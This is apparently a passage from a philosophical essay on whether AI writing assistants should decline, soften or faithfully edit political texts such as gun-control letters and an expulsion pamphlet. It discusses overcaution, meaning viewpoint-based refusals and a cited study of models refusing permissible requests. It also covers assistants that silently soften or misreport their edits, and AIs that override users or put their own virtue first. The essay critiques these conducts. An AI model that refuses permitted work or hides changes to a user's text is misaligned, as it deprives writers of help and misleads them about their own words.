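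It is unclear whether writers would read the marks. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most of the AI's paragraphs untouched, but those paragraphs had no marks showing what had changed. An experiment could test this by giving one group of writers a clean copy of their edited letter and another group a marked copy, then counting how many in each group restore "hothead".

Marking the changes doesn't help with a translation, because every word is new. Someone who writes a letter about guns and doesn't read French can't tell whether the assistant chose a harsh word like *forcené* or a gentler one. Another model could translate the French back into English for comparison, but it might soften the letter too, and the writer wouldn't know which model had softened it.

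## The complicity argument for declining

A bad edit wrongs the writer by changing what they argue. The complicity argument concerns good edits, which may help the writer to wrong somebody else. It has four steps:

1. Publishing this text would be wrong.
2. An assistant that edits the text knowingly contributes to that wrong.
3. Knowingly contributing to a wrong is itself wrong, unless something more important outweighs it.
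4. So, if nothing outweighs it, the assistant should decline.

The gun letters are one test of this argument. A harder test is a request for help with a pamphlet, soon to be printed, that urges the government to expel every member of a religious minority, including citizens.

### How one person shares the blame for another's wrong

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) set out to distinguish the many ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing. In a short summary of the same title (2017), they place complicity between two other relationships. People who commit a wrong together are each fully responsible for it, and someone who pardons a wrong long past contributes nothing to it. An accomplice makes a secondary causal contribution to a wrong that remains somebody else's. If writing a pamphlet is wrong, two people who write it together are joint wrongdoers, and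 someone who proofreads it for them may be an accomplice.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* that people are complicit in a wrong, even if they don't want it to happen, when they contribute willingly and know, or culpably fail to know, that they are contributing and that something is wrong with the result. They apply this to fertility doctors whose clinics push expensive extras with little evidence behind them. A doctor who offers the extras can be complicit without sharing the clinic's interest in profit.

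The degree of blame depends on several factors, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a short commentary on the book, puts into a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how voluntary the help was and how much the helper knew. Badness is how serious the main wrong was. Contribution depends on factors including how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it.

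Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a proofreader who finds the pamphlet repellent corrects its spelling. With full responsibility, a badness of 0.9, a contribution of 0.1 and no shared purpose, the blame is 0.09. If the proofreader instead rewrites the pamphlet so well that the contribution rises to 0.6, the blame is 0.54. When a text wrongs nobody, badness is 0 and there is no wrongful purpose to share, so the blame is 0 however much the helper does. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure real ones. The formula is also crude. Its second half omits badness, so sharing the purpose of a petty wrong adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of an atrocity.

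Catholic moral theology has long distinguished formal from material cooperation in wrongdoing. The ethicist Albino Barrera traces the distinction to the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori, for whom cooperation was formal if the helper shared the wrongdoer's bad will and material if the helper joined only in the act. In *Further Clarity on Co-operation and Morality*, Oderberg (2017) defends a version that does not depend on religious belief. He holds that it is always wrong to cooperate formally or to perform part of the wrongful act oneself, even reluctantly. Supplying the means, for example by holding a ladder or passing on information, can be permissible if the helper has a good enough reason.

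A helper needs a better reason to help when the wrong is graver, the help is closer to it, or the wrongdoer could not easily manage without the help. Oderberg measures closeness mainly by counting the causal steps between the help and the wrong. Someone who blocks a distant road so that a terrorist can plant a bomb is close to the bombing, even if they set up the roadblock weeks before.

Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice has to make any difference. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for a harm if they intentionally take part in it, whatever effect they had. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, describes how this applies to the firebombing of Dresden in the Second World War. A thousand aircraft took part, and just as many people would have died if 999 had flown, so every crew member could truthfully claim to have changed nothing.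 Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, thinks Kutz dismisses causation too quickly. On Gardner's view, accomplices make a difference through what the main wrongdoer does, and help with no effect on the wrongdoer is only a failed attempt at complicity.

### Why disagreement is not enough

All these theories presuppose that somebody commits a wrong. Publishing the pamphlet is plausibly a wrong, since it calls on the state to drive people from their homes because of their religion, and it threatens them even if no government acts on it. Publishing the letter against gun control is not a wrong, because the writer is giving fellow citizens an opinion about what the law should be, which doesn't wrong them even if the opinion is mistaken.

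A supporter of gun control might answer that this mistake kills people. If loose gun laws lead to deaths, an effective letter in favour of them may too, and whoever improved the letter contributed to those deaths. But an opponent could make the same complaint about a letter supporting gun control, which they think leaves families defenceless. If it were wrong to argue for any policy that turns out to be harmful, a large share of the people in every serious political dispute would be wrongdoers, and so would everyone who proofread for them. It would also be harder to find out which policies are harmful, because that takes people willing to argue for both sides.

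Both letters have the same small faults, such as the insult to voters. An assistant that declined to help with one letter because of them would also have to decline the other.

Agreeing with a text doesn't make it harmless either. Suppose a user wrote a letter supporting gun control, included a shopkeeper's home address, and invited readers to make him regret selling rifles. An assistant could agree with everything the user wrote about the law and still have good reason not to improve the letter.

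The agreement test could return, depending on who decides what is wrong. In American religious freedom cases, courts ask whether an objector sincerely believes an act is wrong, not whether the belief is reasonable. Oderberg starts from the same assumption. He requires reasonableness only in judging whether helping with the act would make the objector complicit. If a provider could rely on this rule, it would only need to believe sincerely that publishing the anti-control letter was wrong.

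But the rule is meant to protect people whom the law would otherwise force to act against their beliefs, and it can do so even when they are mistaken. According to Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War*, a doctor who refuses to perform abortions need not show that her beliefs are sound, and the right to object in healthcare covers people who want to act wrongly, much as free expression covers offensive speech. Such a right might entitle a provider to decline the letter, but the complicity argument makes the stronger claim that the provider *should* decline, and sincerity alone can't establish that.

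### Correcting and strengthening

If the pamphlet's author would have printed it uncorrected, fixing the spelling does not cause its publication. The correction can still contribute to the harm, because readers may take a clean text more seriously. It is also close to the wrong in Oderberg's sense, since the author has little left to do but print the pamphlet. But the author could easily do without the correction, so the contribution is small. A translation into a language the author doesn't know is harder to replace, and a new argument for expulsion may be one the author would never have thought of.

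Strengthening a text also differs from correcting it in aim. A proofreader can correct "goverment" while caring only about spelling. Someone choosing the sentence most likely to turn readers against a minority can hardly avoid trying, at least during the task, to turn them against it. Watt (2021), in *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?*, counts help as formal cooperation if the helper intends another person's wrongful choice, including a choice that only prepares for a later wrong. A ghostwriter who strengthens the pamphlet for the money arguably intends such a choice, because the fee depends on making the incitement work. If the wrong is addressing such a text to the public, writing its sentences may even count as committing part of that wrong, which Oderberg rules out whatever the reason.

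Strengthening either of the gun letters raises no such problem. The assistant is then trying to persuade newspaper readers about gun laws, which is an acceptable aim.

The assistant can't see where the edited pamphlet will go, but the kind of request also affects what it can infer about the user's purpose. A translation might be for a printer, but it might also be for a content moderator or a lawyer acting for the minority. People who study or remove propaganda often need it translated or summarised but seldom need it made more persuasive, so a request to strengthen the pamphlet is much better evidence that the user means to publish it.

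### When the user could get the same help elsewhere

Declining may prevent nothing, because the author can try another assistant. This is part of OpenAI's case for its transformation exception.

Gardner discusses an arms dealer who offers the same defence, that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner accepts that the number of sales might be the same either way, but argues that the dealer still has to justify his own. The dealer could cite his competitors' sales as a justification only if he were selling to prevent them, which he plainly is not. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on drug policy, reports the philosopher Gregory Mellema's similar view that if Red sells Pat a gun for a murder, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought one elsewhere or used a kitchen knife.

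Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, have less reason to accept this. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Glover defends their approach to such cases. Its example is a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if you turn it down. MacAskill (2014), writing about career choice, makes the more modest claim, which is hard to reject, that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration.

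One can accept that claim and still reject the arms dealer's excuse. In Oderberg's theory, a person who gives a fraudster a password needs a stronger reason if nobody else could supply it. By the same reasoning, a provider needs only a modest reason to let its model correct spelling that any word processor could correct. It has one, because a general rule of correcting and translating supplied text also serves moderators, researchers and many people whose texts merely look alarming. That reason is the good the service does, so the provider isn't excusing itself by pointing to its competitors.

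But the availability of help elsewhere can't justify everything. Anyone can now download a capable model and run it without the developer's supervision, so help with strengthening a text is also widely available. If that were a good enough excuse, every provider could cite the others and help with the pamphlet. If most of them declined, its author would have a harder time, even if no single refusal would have that effect.

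### What can outweigh a contribution

Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is always wrong to some extent, but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. *Cooperation with Evil*, an introduction to the subject, points out that some contribution is unavoidable because people live among others who do wrong. Oderberg compares such contribution to driving, which pollutes the air a little on every trip but is usually worth it.

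Stanbury and colleagues add that complicity creates a duty to respond, but refusal is only one way to meet it. A person can also challenge what is happening, reduce their part in it, or continue while openly explaining why and raising their concerns. An assistant could correct the pamphlet's spelling, decline to make it more effective, and tell the author why. Showing that help contributes to a wrong is therefore not enough to show that the assistant should decline. There is a further reason to decline when the author asks for a more effective version, since it is hard to think of a good that such a version would serve, but that reason is missing when a moderator needs a translation.

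People also disagree about how much complicity matters. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* discusses whether a doctor may refuse a treatment that could enable a patient to offend again, and supports the view that conventional medical ethics takes complicity too lightly. If AI companies also take it too lightly, they should be more reluctant to help with hateful texts. They would still have no reason to decline the gun letters, because helping with those would not make them complicit in a wrong.

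### Whether the model, the company or its staff would be complicit

Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame multiplies both of its terms by responsibility, so a helper with no responsibility deserves no blame. A bank teller who hands over money under threat is therefore complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy. A model that is not a moral agent would also have no responsibility, though not because of coercion.

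Some philosophers think software could be a moral agent. MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* summarises Jen Semler's argument that moral agency requires four capacities: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Semler argues that an entity could have all four without being conscious. The argument leaves open whether any current assistant has them, and moral understanding is probably the hardest to establish.

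If the model can't be complicit, the company still can, because it chose to offer the service and set the rules. But although the model processes the pamphlet's text, normally nobody at the company has read it. The company therefore bears responsibility while knowing only that some of its users' texts are hateful.

Stanbury and colleagues use the term wilful ignorance for cases where someone does not know about a problem but could or should. A company whose model can recognise a call for mass expulsion can't defend itself by saying that no employee saw it. But the company makes no separate decision about each author, so it has to justify a policy for kinds of text and kinds of edit. Oderberg requires a stronger reason for helping when harm is more likely, and a company can estimate that likelihood much better for a whole class of requests than for one user.

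An engineer who worked on the model is further from the pamphlet. On Kutz's account, the engineer can't escape accountability by pointing out that the model would have worked just as well without them. But the engineer intentionally takes part in the company's project, not in the pamphleteer's. Levine raises a similar case, in which a military unit kills a civilian and it is unclear whether a reporter travelling with the unit belongs to the group. The engineer's position is easier to settle. If the company's policy on such pamphlets is defensible, its staff have little to answer for, and if it is reckless, they share some responsibility for it.

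It makes no practical difference to the user who would have been complicit. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an AI system's refusal is real disobedience towards the user even if a developer programmed the system to refuse.

### Refusing for the sake of integrity

Another version of the argument holds that an agent should not lend its skill to what it rejects, even when there is no victim. Gardner's paper opens with a remark in this spirit by the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that lies may come into the world, "but not through me". This version does support an agreement test, because people can reject an opinion without thinking it is wrong to publish it.

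The case for respecting people's integrity rests partly on how violating it harms them. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a review of 58 articles, reports that authors describe acting against one's conscience as a kind of self-betrayal, with effects including guilt, moral distress and burnout. An AI assistant probably does not suffer any of these when it corrects a letter. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that even artificial moral agents would differ from human ones in moral status and emotions, because they would lack conscious experience. This part of the case would be stronger if some models turned out to be conscious.

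Complicity would still be a weak reason to decline the gun letter. The doctors in the review object to taking part in a death, which is much more serious than helping someone express an opinion. A doctor can set a patient's broken arm while disliking the patient's politics without betraying any principle.

Conscientious objection also causes fewer problems when objectors differ, because a patient whom one doctor refuses can see another. A single AI model talks to millions of people and would object to the same opinions in every conversation, so its objection would act as a general rule rather than a personal scruple. The rule might also be erratic, since the models that Huang and colleagues tested shifted their stated views when only the grammar of a statement changed.

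*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) includes a set of principles for an AI that puts its own virtue first. Under these principles, helping people is commendable only "insofar as it is conducive to exercising those virtues", so the letter-writer's interest in a well-written letter would matter only as an opportunity for the assistant to act well. This seems backwards, because an assistant's purpose is to help people.

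Recent work on machines that refuse instructions usually starts from more serious grounds than a difference of opinion. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) covers systems that may refuse or modify instructions that conflict with safety, moral norms or the user's own underlying intent. *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* considers weapons that could refuse illegal orders. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible refusal needs a justification, a way for people to override it, and careful tracking of security risks and who becomes liable. An assistant that declined the anti-control letter out of disagreement could offer only its opinion as justification, and a user who could override the refusal presumably would do so at once.

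An AI can also disobey by editing. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* describes a writing aid that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. Overriding a writer's choices this way in an opinionated letter would be worse than declining to help, because a writer who is refused at least knows it and still has the original text.

### Refusing to avoid association

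A provider might decline to help with a text only because it does not want to be associated with the opinion. Reputation is a legitimate business concern, and OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of its Model Spec. Courts have had to decide when businesses may refuse to carry a message they disagree with.

In most editing, however, nobody could connect the provider to the finished text. The newspaper prints the writer's name under the letter, not the name of the software that corrected it. A provider does run a risk if a user posts a screenshot of the conversation or a journalist tests what the assistant will agree to do. But any embarrassing story that results is much more likely to be about the expulsion pamphlet than a letter about gun laws.

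An agreement test would increase the risk of complicity. If an assistant helps people on every side, nobody can infer the provider's opinion from a letter it corrected, but if it helped only with opinions the provider shared, every corrected letter would be evidence of the provider's approval. Mellema treats condoning a harm, by endorsing it openly or implicitly, as one form of complicity. A company that chose which causes to help would find it much harder to deny that it condoned them.

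Refusals also send a message. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, studied the language chatbots use when they decline requests they treat as unsafe. The refusals open with an apology but tend to make the request seem more morally serious. Someone who asked only for help with a letter may get the impression that their opinion is improper, so refusing can make a stronger political statement than correcting the letter's spelling.

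### Responsibility for refusing

A provider is also responsible for the effects of its refusals, in one respect more directly than for the effects of its help. If its assistant improves the pamphlet, any harm still depends on the author's decision to publish. But if the assistant declines to help with letters from one side of the gun debate, no other wrongdoer comes between the provider and the effect on the debate. So if tilting the debate this way is wrong, the provider is, in Gardner's terms, the main wrongdoer rather than an accomplice.

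Suppose 100,000 people on each side of the gun control debate ask for help with a letter in a year, and the assistant declines one in ten of the letters against gun control. Ten thousand opponents of gun control then have to find other help, send a weaker letter or give up. Each of them sees one refusal, and only the provider is well placed to see the pattern.

This objection can't rule out every selective refusal, because declining to strengthen the expulsion pamphlet also disadvantages one side of a debate. But it does mean the provider needs a reason it could give to people who disagree about the issue. The pamphlet's threat to the minority is such a reason, and the same reason would apply to a pamphlet calling for the expulsion of any other group. The provider's opinion about gun laws doesn't qualify, because people on the other side hold theirs just as sincerely.

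Providers can't avoid responsibility by declining whenever a text might be wrong, either. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust or that people otherwise had no obligation to follow. The models declined 75% of the time, even when they engaged with the reason the rule should not bind the user. Such refusals harm the people subject to those rules.

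These were not editing requests, but similar caution could affect political writing. *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter about the research, warns that the problem may become more urgent under increasingly authoritarian governments. If the expulsion became law, a member of the minority might ask an assistant to correct a leaflet urging neighbours to hide families from the police. An assistant that treated all lawbreaking as wrong would decline, which would make the expulsion slightly easier to carry out.

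## The autonomy argument for helping

The autonomy argument is about the person who wrote the text. It has four steps:

1. People have authority over what they say in their own name.
2. Help from an AI assistant has become an ordinary means of saying it.
3. A provider interferes with that authority if its assistant withholds help, or bends the text, because of the writer's viewpoint.
4. So the help should not depend on viewpoint.

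The first step is hard to deny for the gun letters, because each writer answers to readers for the whole letter, and nobody can fairly answer for words that someone else controls. The third step supports both equal access and faithfulness. Most of the disagreement is about whether people need this help, and whether an assistant that declines takes anything away from them.

### What free expression protects

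Defenders of free expression disagree about whom it mainly benefits, and this affects what their theories imply for editing. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill focused mostly on listeners. He argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who reject it even more than those who hold it. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is false, they lose the clearer understanding that comes from arguing against it.

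Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them", in their most persuasive form. An assistant that softens the letter against gun control does a disservice to supporters of gun control, because they then answer a weaker case than the writer made. Strengthening the letter gives them a better case to answer. But if the assistant adds a comparison of counties that the writer has never thought about, readers are no longer hearing that argument from someone who understands it.

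A provider might say it is judging only whether the letter is harmful, not whether it is false. Mill replied to a similar defence that an opinion's usefulness is also a matter of opinion, and just as open to dispute. He also considered the objection that everyone has to act on uncertain beliefs, as governments do when they impose taxes. He answered that relying on a belief because it has survived every challenge is very different from using it to justify preventing challenges. A company convinced that gun control saves lives can publish its reasons or donate to a campaign. But if it uses that conviction to decide whose letters to correct, it weakens the criticism that could show it was wrong.

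In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that a government may not justify restricting speech by the harm of people forming false beliefs, or by the harm they do because a speaker has convinced them that an act is worth doing. He based this limit on the autonomy of audiences. If it also applied to providers, a provider could not justify declining the anti-control letter on the grounds that readers might believe it and vote for looser laws.

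Scanlon later rejected this approach. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), he explains that the limit would undermine legitimate laws against false advertising, and that it was a mistake to derive it from a general idea of autonomy. He now begins with the varied reasons people have to care about expression as speakers, audiences and bystanders. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on the 1972 essay for an argument favouring wide tolerance of expression.

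The case for helping the letter-writers doesn't depend on the abandoned principle, because they want to influence policy and their readers have reason to want to know what other citizens think. Scanlon adds that a defence of the right to speak has to appeal to a value that both sides of a dispute can recognise. People who disagree about tax cuts, for example, can both value being able to state their opinions on public policy. Likewise, both letter-writers could accept a rule that lets each of them say what they mean, but only the one who holds a particular opinion about guns could accept a rule that favours it.

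The philosopher and legal scholar Seana Shiffrin argues in *A Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011) that people often can't fully identify a complex thought, let alone evaluate it, until they have put it into words. Speech lets them try out an idea and qualify or retract it before they commit to it. On this view, drafting is part of thinking, so help with a letter can matter even if the writer never sends it. An opponent of gun control who sees the argument laid out clearly may notice that evidence from one town proves very little.

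This theory also suggests that help can go too far. Shiffrin wants people to be able to share their thoughts in "an unscripted and authentic way". Someone who asks for a spelling check has already formed the thoughts in the letter, but someone who asks for five new arguments and accepts them all may have skipped the thinking Shiffrin wants to protect. The autonomy argument is therefore strongest for correction and translation, and weaker when the assistant supplies much of the content. The complicity argument is weakest for correction, so even someone undecided between the two has little reason to refuse a request to check spelling.

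Critics also find Shiffrin's approach too narrow in whom it benefits. Bresolin (2026), in *Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Theory of Freedom of Speech*, reports the legal scholar Vincent Blasi's worry that a theory centred on thinking mainly benefits intellectuals, reformers, students and artists. Editing help partly answers this worry, because the people it helps most are often those who have something to say but find writing difficult.

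### When declining is more than withholding a favour

A neighbour who declines to proofread a letter hasn't censored anyone. The writer can still send the letter as it is. An assistant that declines also leaves the writer no worse off than before they asked, so it isn't obvious that declining interferes with anything.

Scanlon raises a similar question about governments and says he is unsure of the answer. Freedom of expression clearly requires some positive help, such as police protection for unpopular speakers. Whether it requires everything that would improve public discussion, such as longer library hours, is less clear. He also asks whether the government's reason matters. For example, a government might underfund schools to keep taxes low or because it thinks an uneducated public is safer.

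Withholding help surely does matter when the reason is a person's viewpoint. A library that closes at five hasn't interfered with anyone's opinions. If it stayed open until eight but sent opponents of gun control home at five, they would have the same hours as before but a much stronger complaint. An assistant that corrects letters about guns for only one side gives the other side that same complaint, because its help depends on the writer's opinion. An assistant that handles Icelandic badly does not.

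Still, a public library has duties that a neighbour doesn't, and an AI provider is a private company. Whether the provider should have as much freedom as the neighbour depends on how much people rely on it and how easily they can go elsewhere.

Suppose two opponents of gun control ask for help with their writing. One is a retired teacher whose daughter edits a magazine, and the other is a dyslexic electrician who had never had a letter printed until he started using an assistant. A refusal would delay the teacher by five minutes, but it may keep the electrician out of the newspaper. Mill saw a similar difference in the effects of social disapproval, which he thought was as powerful as law against people whose income depended on the goodwill of others, while the financially secure could put up with it.

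Under Scanlon's 1972 theory, a policy should also distribute access to the means of expression fairly. A viewpoint rule does badly on this test because it puts one side at a disadvantage. It most harms people on that side who write poorly in the language they need, including many who learned it as adults.

It is unclear how many users are in the electrician's position. The economist David Deming, who worked on the study of ChatGPT use, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that most "writing" requests involve tasks such as summarising documents, critiquing op-eds, cutting 1,000 words to 800 or translating a text into Farsi. Someone who can't write Farsi needs help much more than someone who could cut 200 words alone. The second step of the autonomy argument is therefore true for some users and exaggerated for others. A provider usually can't tell which users depend on its help, so its rule has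 to work for those who do.

The small number of providers makes refusals harder to avoid. Suppose each human editor has a one-in-ten chance of turning down a letter against gun control, and editors decide independently. A writer who asks three editors would then fail to get help only once in a thousand cases. If three AI assistants also each refuse a tenth of such letters, but all refuse the same tenth, a writer who tries all three still has a one-in-ten chance of getting no help.

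Current assistants don't agree this closely about what to refuse, as the Oversight Board's test showed, so a persistent user could probably find one that will help. Biased edits are harder to escape, because most of the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested leaned the same way. OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition may limit refusals, but users won't leave because of biased edits they haven't noticed.

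Several theorists think private companies can have enough power over speech to take on duties like those of a state. According to Bresolin, Shiffrin argues in *Speech Matters* (2014) that people have a moral claim against private as well as state censorship. Shiffrin thinks constitutions are right to concentrate on the state because of its size and reach, but concedes that this reasoning weakens where "private entities control vast resources". The legal scholar Dawood (2025) similarly warns that dominant private actors who control the means of communication can threaten free speech. OpenAI expects AI to become a technology "analogous to basic internet infrastructure", which makes it hard for the company to claim the same freedom as a private individual.

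Government pressure is a further reason for caution. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) describes how states pressure the companies that run the internet to regulate speech for them. A provider that already refused to help with some letters because of their opinions would be a convenient target, because a government would only have to ask it to change which opinions it refused.

### Why a silent change is worse than a refusal

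If the assistant openly declines to help with the letter against gun control, the writer still has the draft and can try another assistant, ask a friend or send it with the mistakes. But suppose the assistant changes "gun laws fail" to "the evidence on gun laws is mixed", and the writer doesn't notice. The writer then signs a position they don't hold, which readers take as theirs, and has no reason to look for better help.

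Shiffrin's discussion of compulsory pledges helps explain what is wrong with a silent edit. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. Shiffrin notes that a forced pledge arguably does little to stop pupils expressing themselves faithfully, as long as everyone knows it is compulsory and the pupils are free to disavow it. A silent edit lacks both safeguards, because readers don't know that anyone changed the letter and the writer can't disavow a sentence they haven't noticed.

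Shiffrin objects to the pledge mainly because it tries to influence pupils' minds in ways that bypass their judgement, partly by exploiting their sincerity. A silent edit involves no force and often isn't meant to persuade the writer, but it could have a similar effect. If a neighbour challenges the printed letter, the writer may find it easier to defend the milder claim than to admit they hadn't read the letter closely. Jakesch and colleagues found that an opinionated writing assistant affected people's own views as well as their posts.

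The writer bears some responsibility for reading the letter before sending it. A writer who sees the change and keeps it has no complaint, because authority over one's own words includes the authority to adopt someone else's. But how closely a writer should read depends on the request. Someone who asks for a stronger argument should expect new sentences, while someone who asks for a spelling check has no reason to look for a new conclusion. People who rely on the help are also the least able to check it. For example, a writer with limited English may not know that "concern" is much weaker than "disgrace".

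An assistant can hide a change without stating anything false. Bresolin describes an example from the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, in which someone who is asked about having children replies "I have a cat", intending to mislead. McGowan argues that this is wrong for the same reason a lie is. "I corrected three spelling mistakes" is just as misleading if the assistant also made other changes. Deliberately half-hearted help is also concealment, because the writer will assume the letter is as good as the assistant could make it.

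A slightly softened letter may be better than no letter for a writer with a deadline tonight and nobody else to ask. But the assistant can offer that version openly and explain what it changed, so even then it has no excuse for softening the letter without telling the writer.

### The freedom of readers and providers

Readers have autonomy too, and a polished letter may persuade them of something its argument doesn't support. Scanlon's example of false advertising shows that this concern has some weight, and Shiffrin gives no basic protection to speech that aims to distort a listener's thinking, such as fraud. These are reasons not to invent a statistic for either letter, but they don't justify weakening one letter because readers might agree with it. That would treat readers as unable to judge an honest opinion. Readers also have an interest in knowing what the writer thinks, and a softened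 letter misinforms them about that.

A provider may object that it has freedom of speech and association too. Human editors have these freedoms, and a freelance editor who supports gun control may choose to work only for campaigns she believes in. Shiffrin values associations partly because their members develop ideas together, so a gun-control group could fairly build an editing tool for its own members and tell everyone that the tool serves only one side. A general-purpose assistant is different because its users haven't joined to promote anything, and most of them would not expect its help to depend on their politics.

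In Shiffrin's view, a company's claim to free speech is also weaker than an individual's, because market pressure shapes much of what businesses say. She accepts that some people in business are sincere believers. But if a provider's founders want stricter gun laws, they can publish an article arguing for them. Letting their model correct the spelling in a stranger's letter doesn't stop them from doing so, and readers won't take the letter as the company's opinion.

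The provider may well have a legal right to refuse, and a law forcing it to edit every text would give the state considerable power over what its models produce. The autonomy argument does not need such a law, because it concerns how the provider should use its freedom. It also does not oblige the provider to help with the expulsion pamphlet. The pamphlet's author has the same authority over their own words as anyone else, but the provider can refuse in order to protect the bystanders the pamphlet threatens, rather than because it objects to an opinion.

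### When a comment respects the writer

An assistant can respect a writer's authority and still point out faults in the letter. Mill thought people can rely on their own judgement only if others can correct it, and that wise people look for objections. Shiffrin also thinks people need others' reactions to form true beliefs. Many writers would want to know about a weakness before an opponent found it, and OpenAI says people have asked for critical feedback.

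A good comment on either gun letter would be, "An opponent may say that one town over one year proves little. I have left the sentence as it is." This is brief and about the argument, and the writer is free to ignore it. The assistant should deliver it with the finished corrections but outside the letter, so that the writer can't publish it by accident. Both writers should get the same comment.

Equal treatment means applying the same standard to both sides, even if one writer gets more comments. If only one letter contained a false statistic, the assistant would need to tell only its writer. It can also fairly give the two writers different advice about their readers. Mill observed that people with unpopular opinions get a hearing only if they express themselves with great moderation, while the majority can be much ruder. Both letters tell opponents they should be ashamed, which is close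 to what he called the worst offence in a polemic, treating the other side as immoral. In a town full of gun owners, the supporter of gun control would probably lose more readers with this line, so the assistant could reasonably warn only that writer. The warning is fair if, in a town that favoured strict laws, it would go to the opponent of gun control instead.

A comment becomes pressure when ignoring it has consequences for the writer. An assistant that corrects the letter only after the writer agrees to mention the other side is bargaining over the content. Asking the writer to justify publishing such a letter has a similar effect, especially on someone who has no other source of help. Repetition can also turn information into pressure. Shiffrin lists repetition among the illicit ways the compulsory pledge influences thought. Once the writer has decided to keep the sentence about the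 cousin's town, the assistant should not repeat its objection after every round of edits.

Disclaimers about the topic, such as Gemma's warnings to Swiss court staff, don't help anyone improve the text, so they are harder to defend than comments on the argument.

Even accurate and useful comments can be unfair if only one side gets them. Suppose an assistant points out the weak inference to every opponent of gun control and to none of its supporters. Each comment would be true, but across thousands of conversations the practice would resemble "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth, which Mill feared more than open conflict between opinions. Opponents might lose confidence in their letters or find better evidence, while supporters would go on believing that one town proves gun laws work.

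## The argument that the assistant is a neutral tool

A word processor never comments on a letter's argument, fairly or unfairly, and few people would want one that did. The neutral-tool argument asks for the same silence from an AI assistant:

1. A word processor does not judge what people type, and nobody blames it for the result.
2. An assistant that edits text is the same kind of thing.
3. So it should serve all viewpoints, and the user alone is responsible for the text.

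The argument is attractive because people can apply it without forming an opinion about guns. But it has two conclusions, one about whom the assistant should serve and one about who is responsible for the text, and one could be right without the other.

### Whether any tool is neutral

The claim about word processors rests on a general view called the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its uses are. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, illustrates it with a knife, which can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. He reports that philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis, although it remains popular with the public and with developers. An essay from the IEET, a technology think tank, suggests that developers like the thesis because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for the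 harm their inventions do.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt is one of the few to defend at length the thesis that tools are neutral. Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, argues that if objects contained values, we should be able to find them by examining the objects, and we can't. He was partly answering Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, who argued that technical things can "embody specific forms of power and authority". Winner's famous example was the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. In his account, the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses so that Black people who relied on public transport couldn't reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's objection would apply even if it were true. A blueprint lists a bridge's height alongside its other measurements, and nothing in it marks the height as racist.

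Miller replies that a value can be present without anyone noticing it. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, but most passers-by just see a bench. He also thinks investigators can often find such values, for instance in design documents. Under the test he proposes, an object embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason.

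Embedded values are easier to detect in an AI assistant than in a bridge. A tester can submit hundreds of texts and see which way the edits lean, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, even though nobody can point to a preference for gun control among the model's billions of parameters. Miller's test would detect a rule that a provider built in to soften only letters against gun control. It might not detect a lean that appeared by accident when the provider trained the model to sound friendly, because friendliness is another reason for the same features. But Miller offers the test only as one sufficient sign of embedded values, so an assistant may have them even if the test doesn't detect them.

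Even if Pitt is right that only people have values, this helps the neutral-tool argument less than it seems to. If a writer asks for a spelling check and the assistant changes "gun laws fail" to "the evidence on gun laws is mixed", the writer didn't choose that change. On Pitt's view, we should look to the choices of the people who trained the model and wrote its instructions. The slogan in his title may protect the maker of a gun that fires where its owner aims, but this assistant didn't do what the writer asked.

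### How far the comparison with a word processor goes

One test of the comparison is whether two competent editors with opposite politics would make the same change. Both would correct "goverment", so for most spelling the assistant is like a word processor. The few exceptions affect word processors too. "Kiev" comes from the Russian name for Ukraine's capital and "Kyiv" from the Ukrainian name, so underlining either one is a small political choice, though the user can see the underlining and ignore it.

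Correcting grammar is a little more likely to change what a text implies. Many grammar checkers discourage the passive voice, but putting "A man was shot at the protest" in the active voice requires a new subject, and choosing "police" instead of "someone" adds an accusation.

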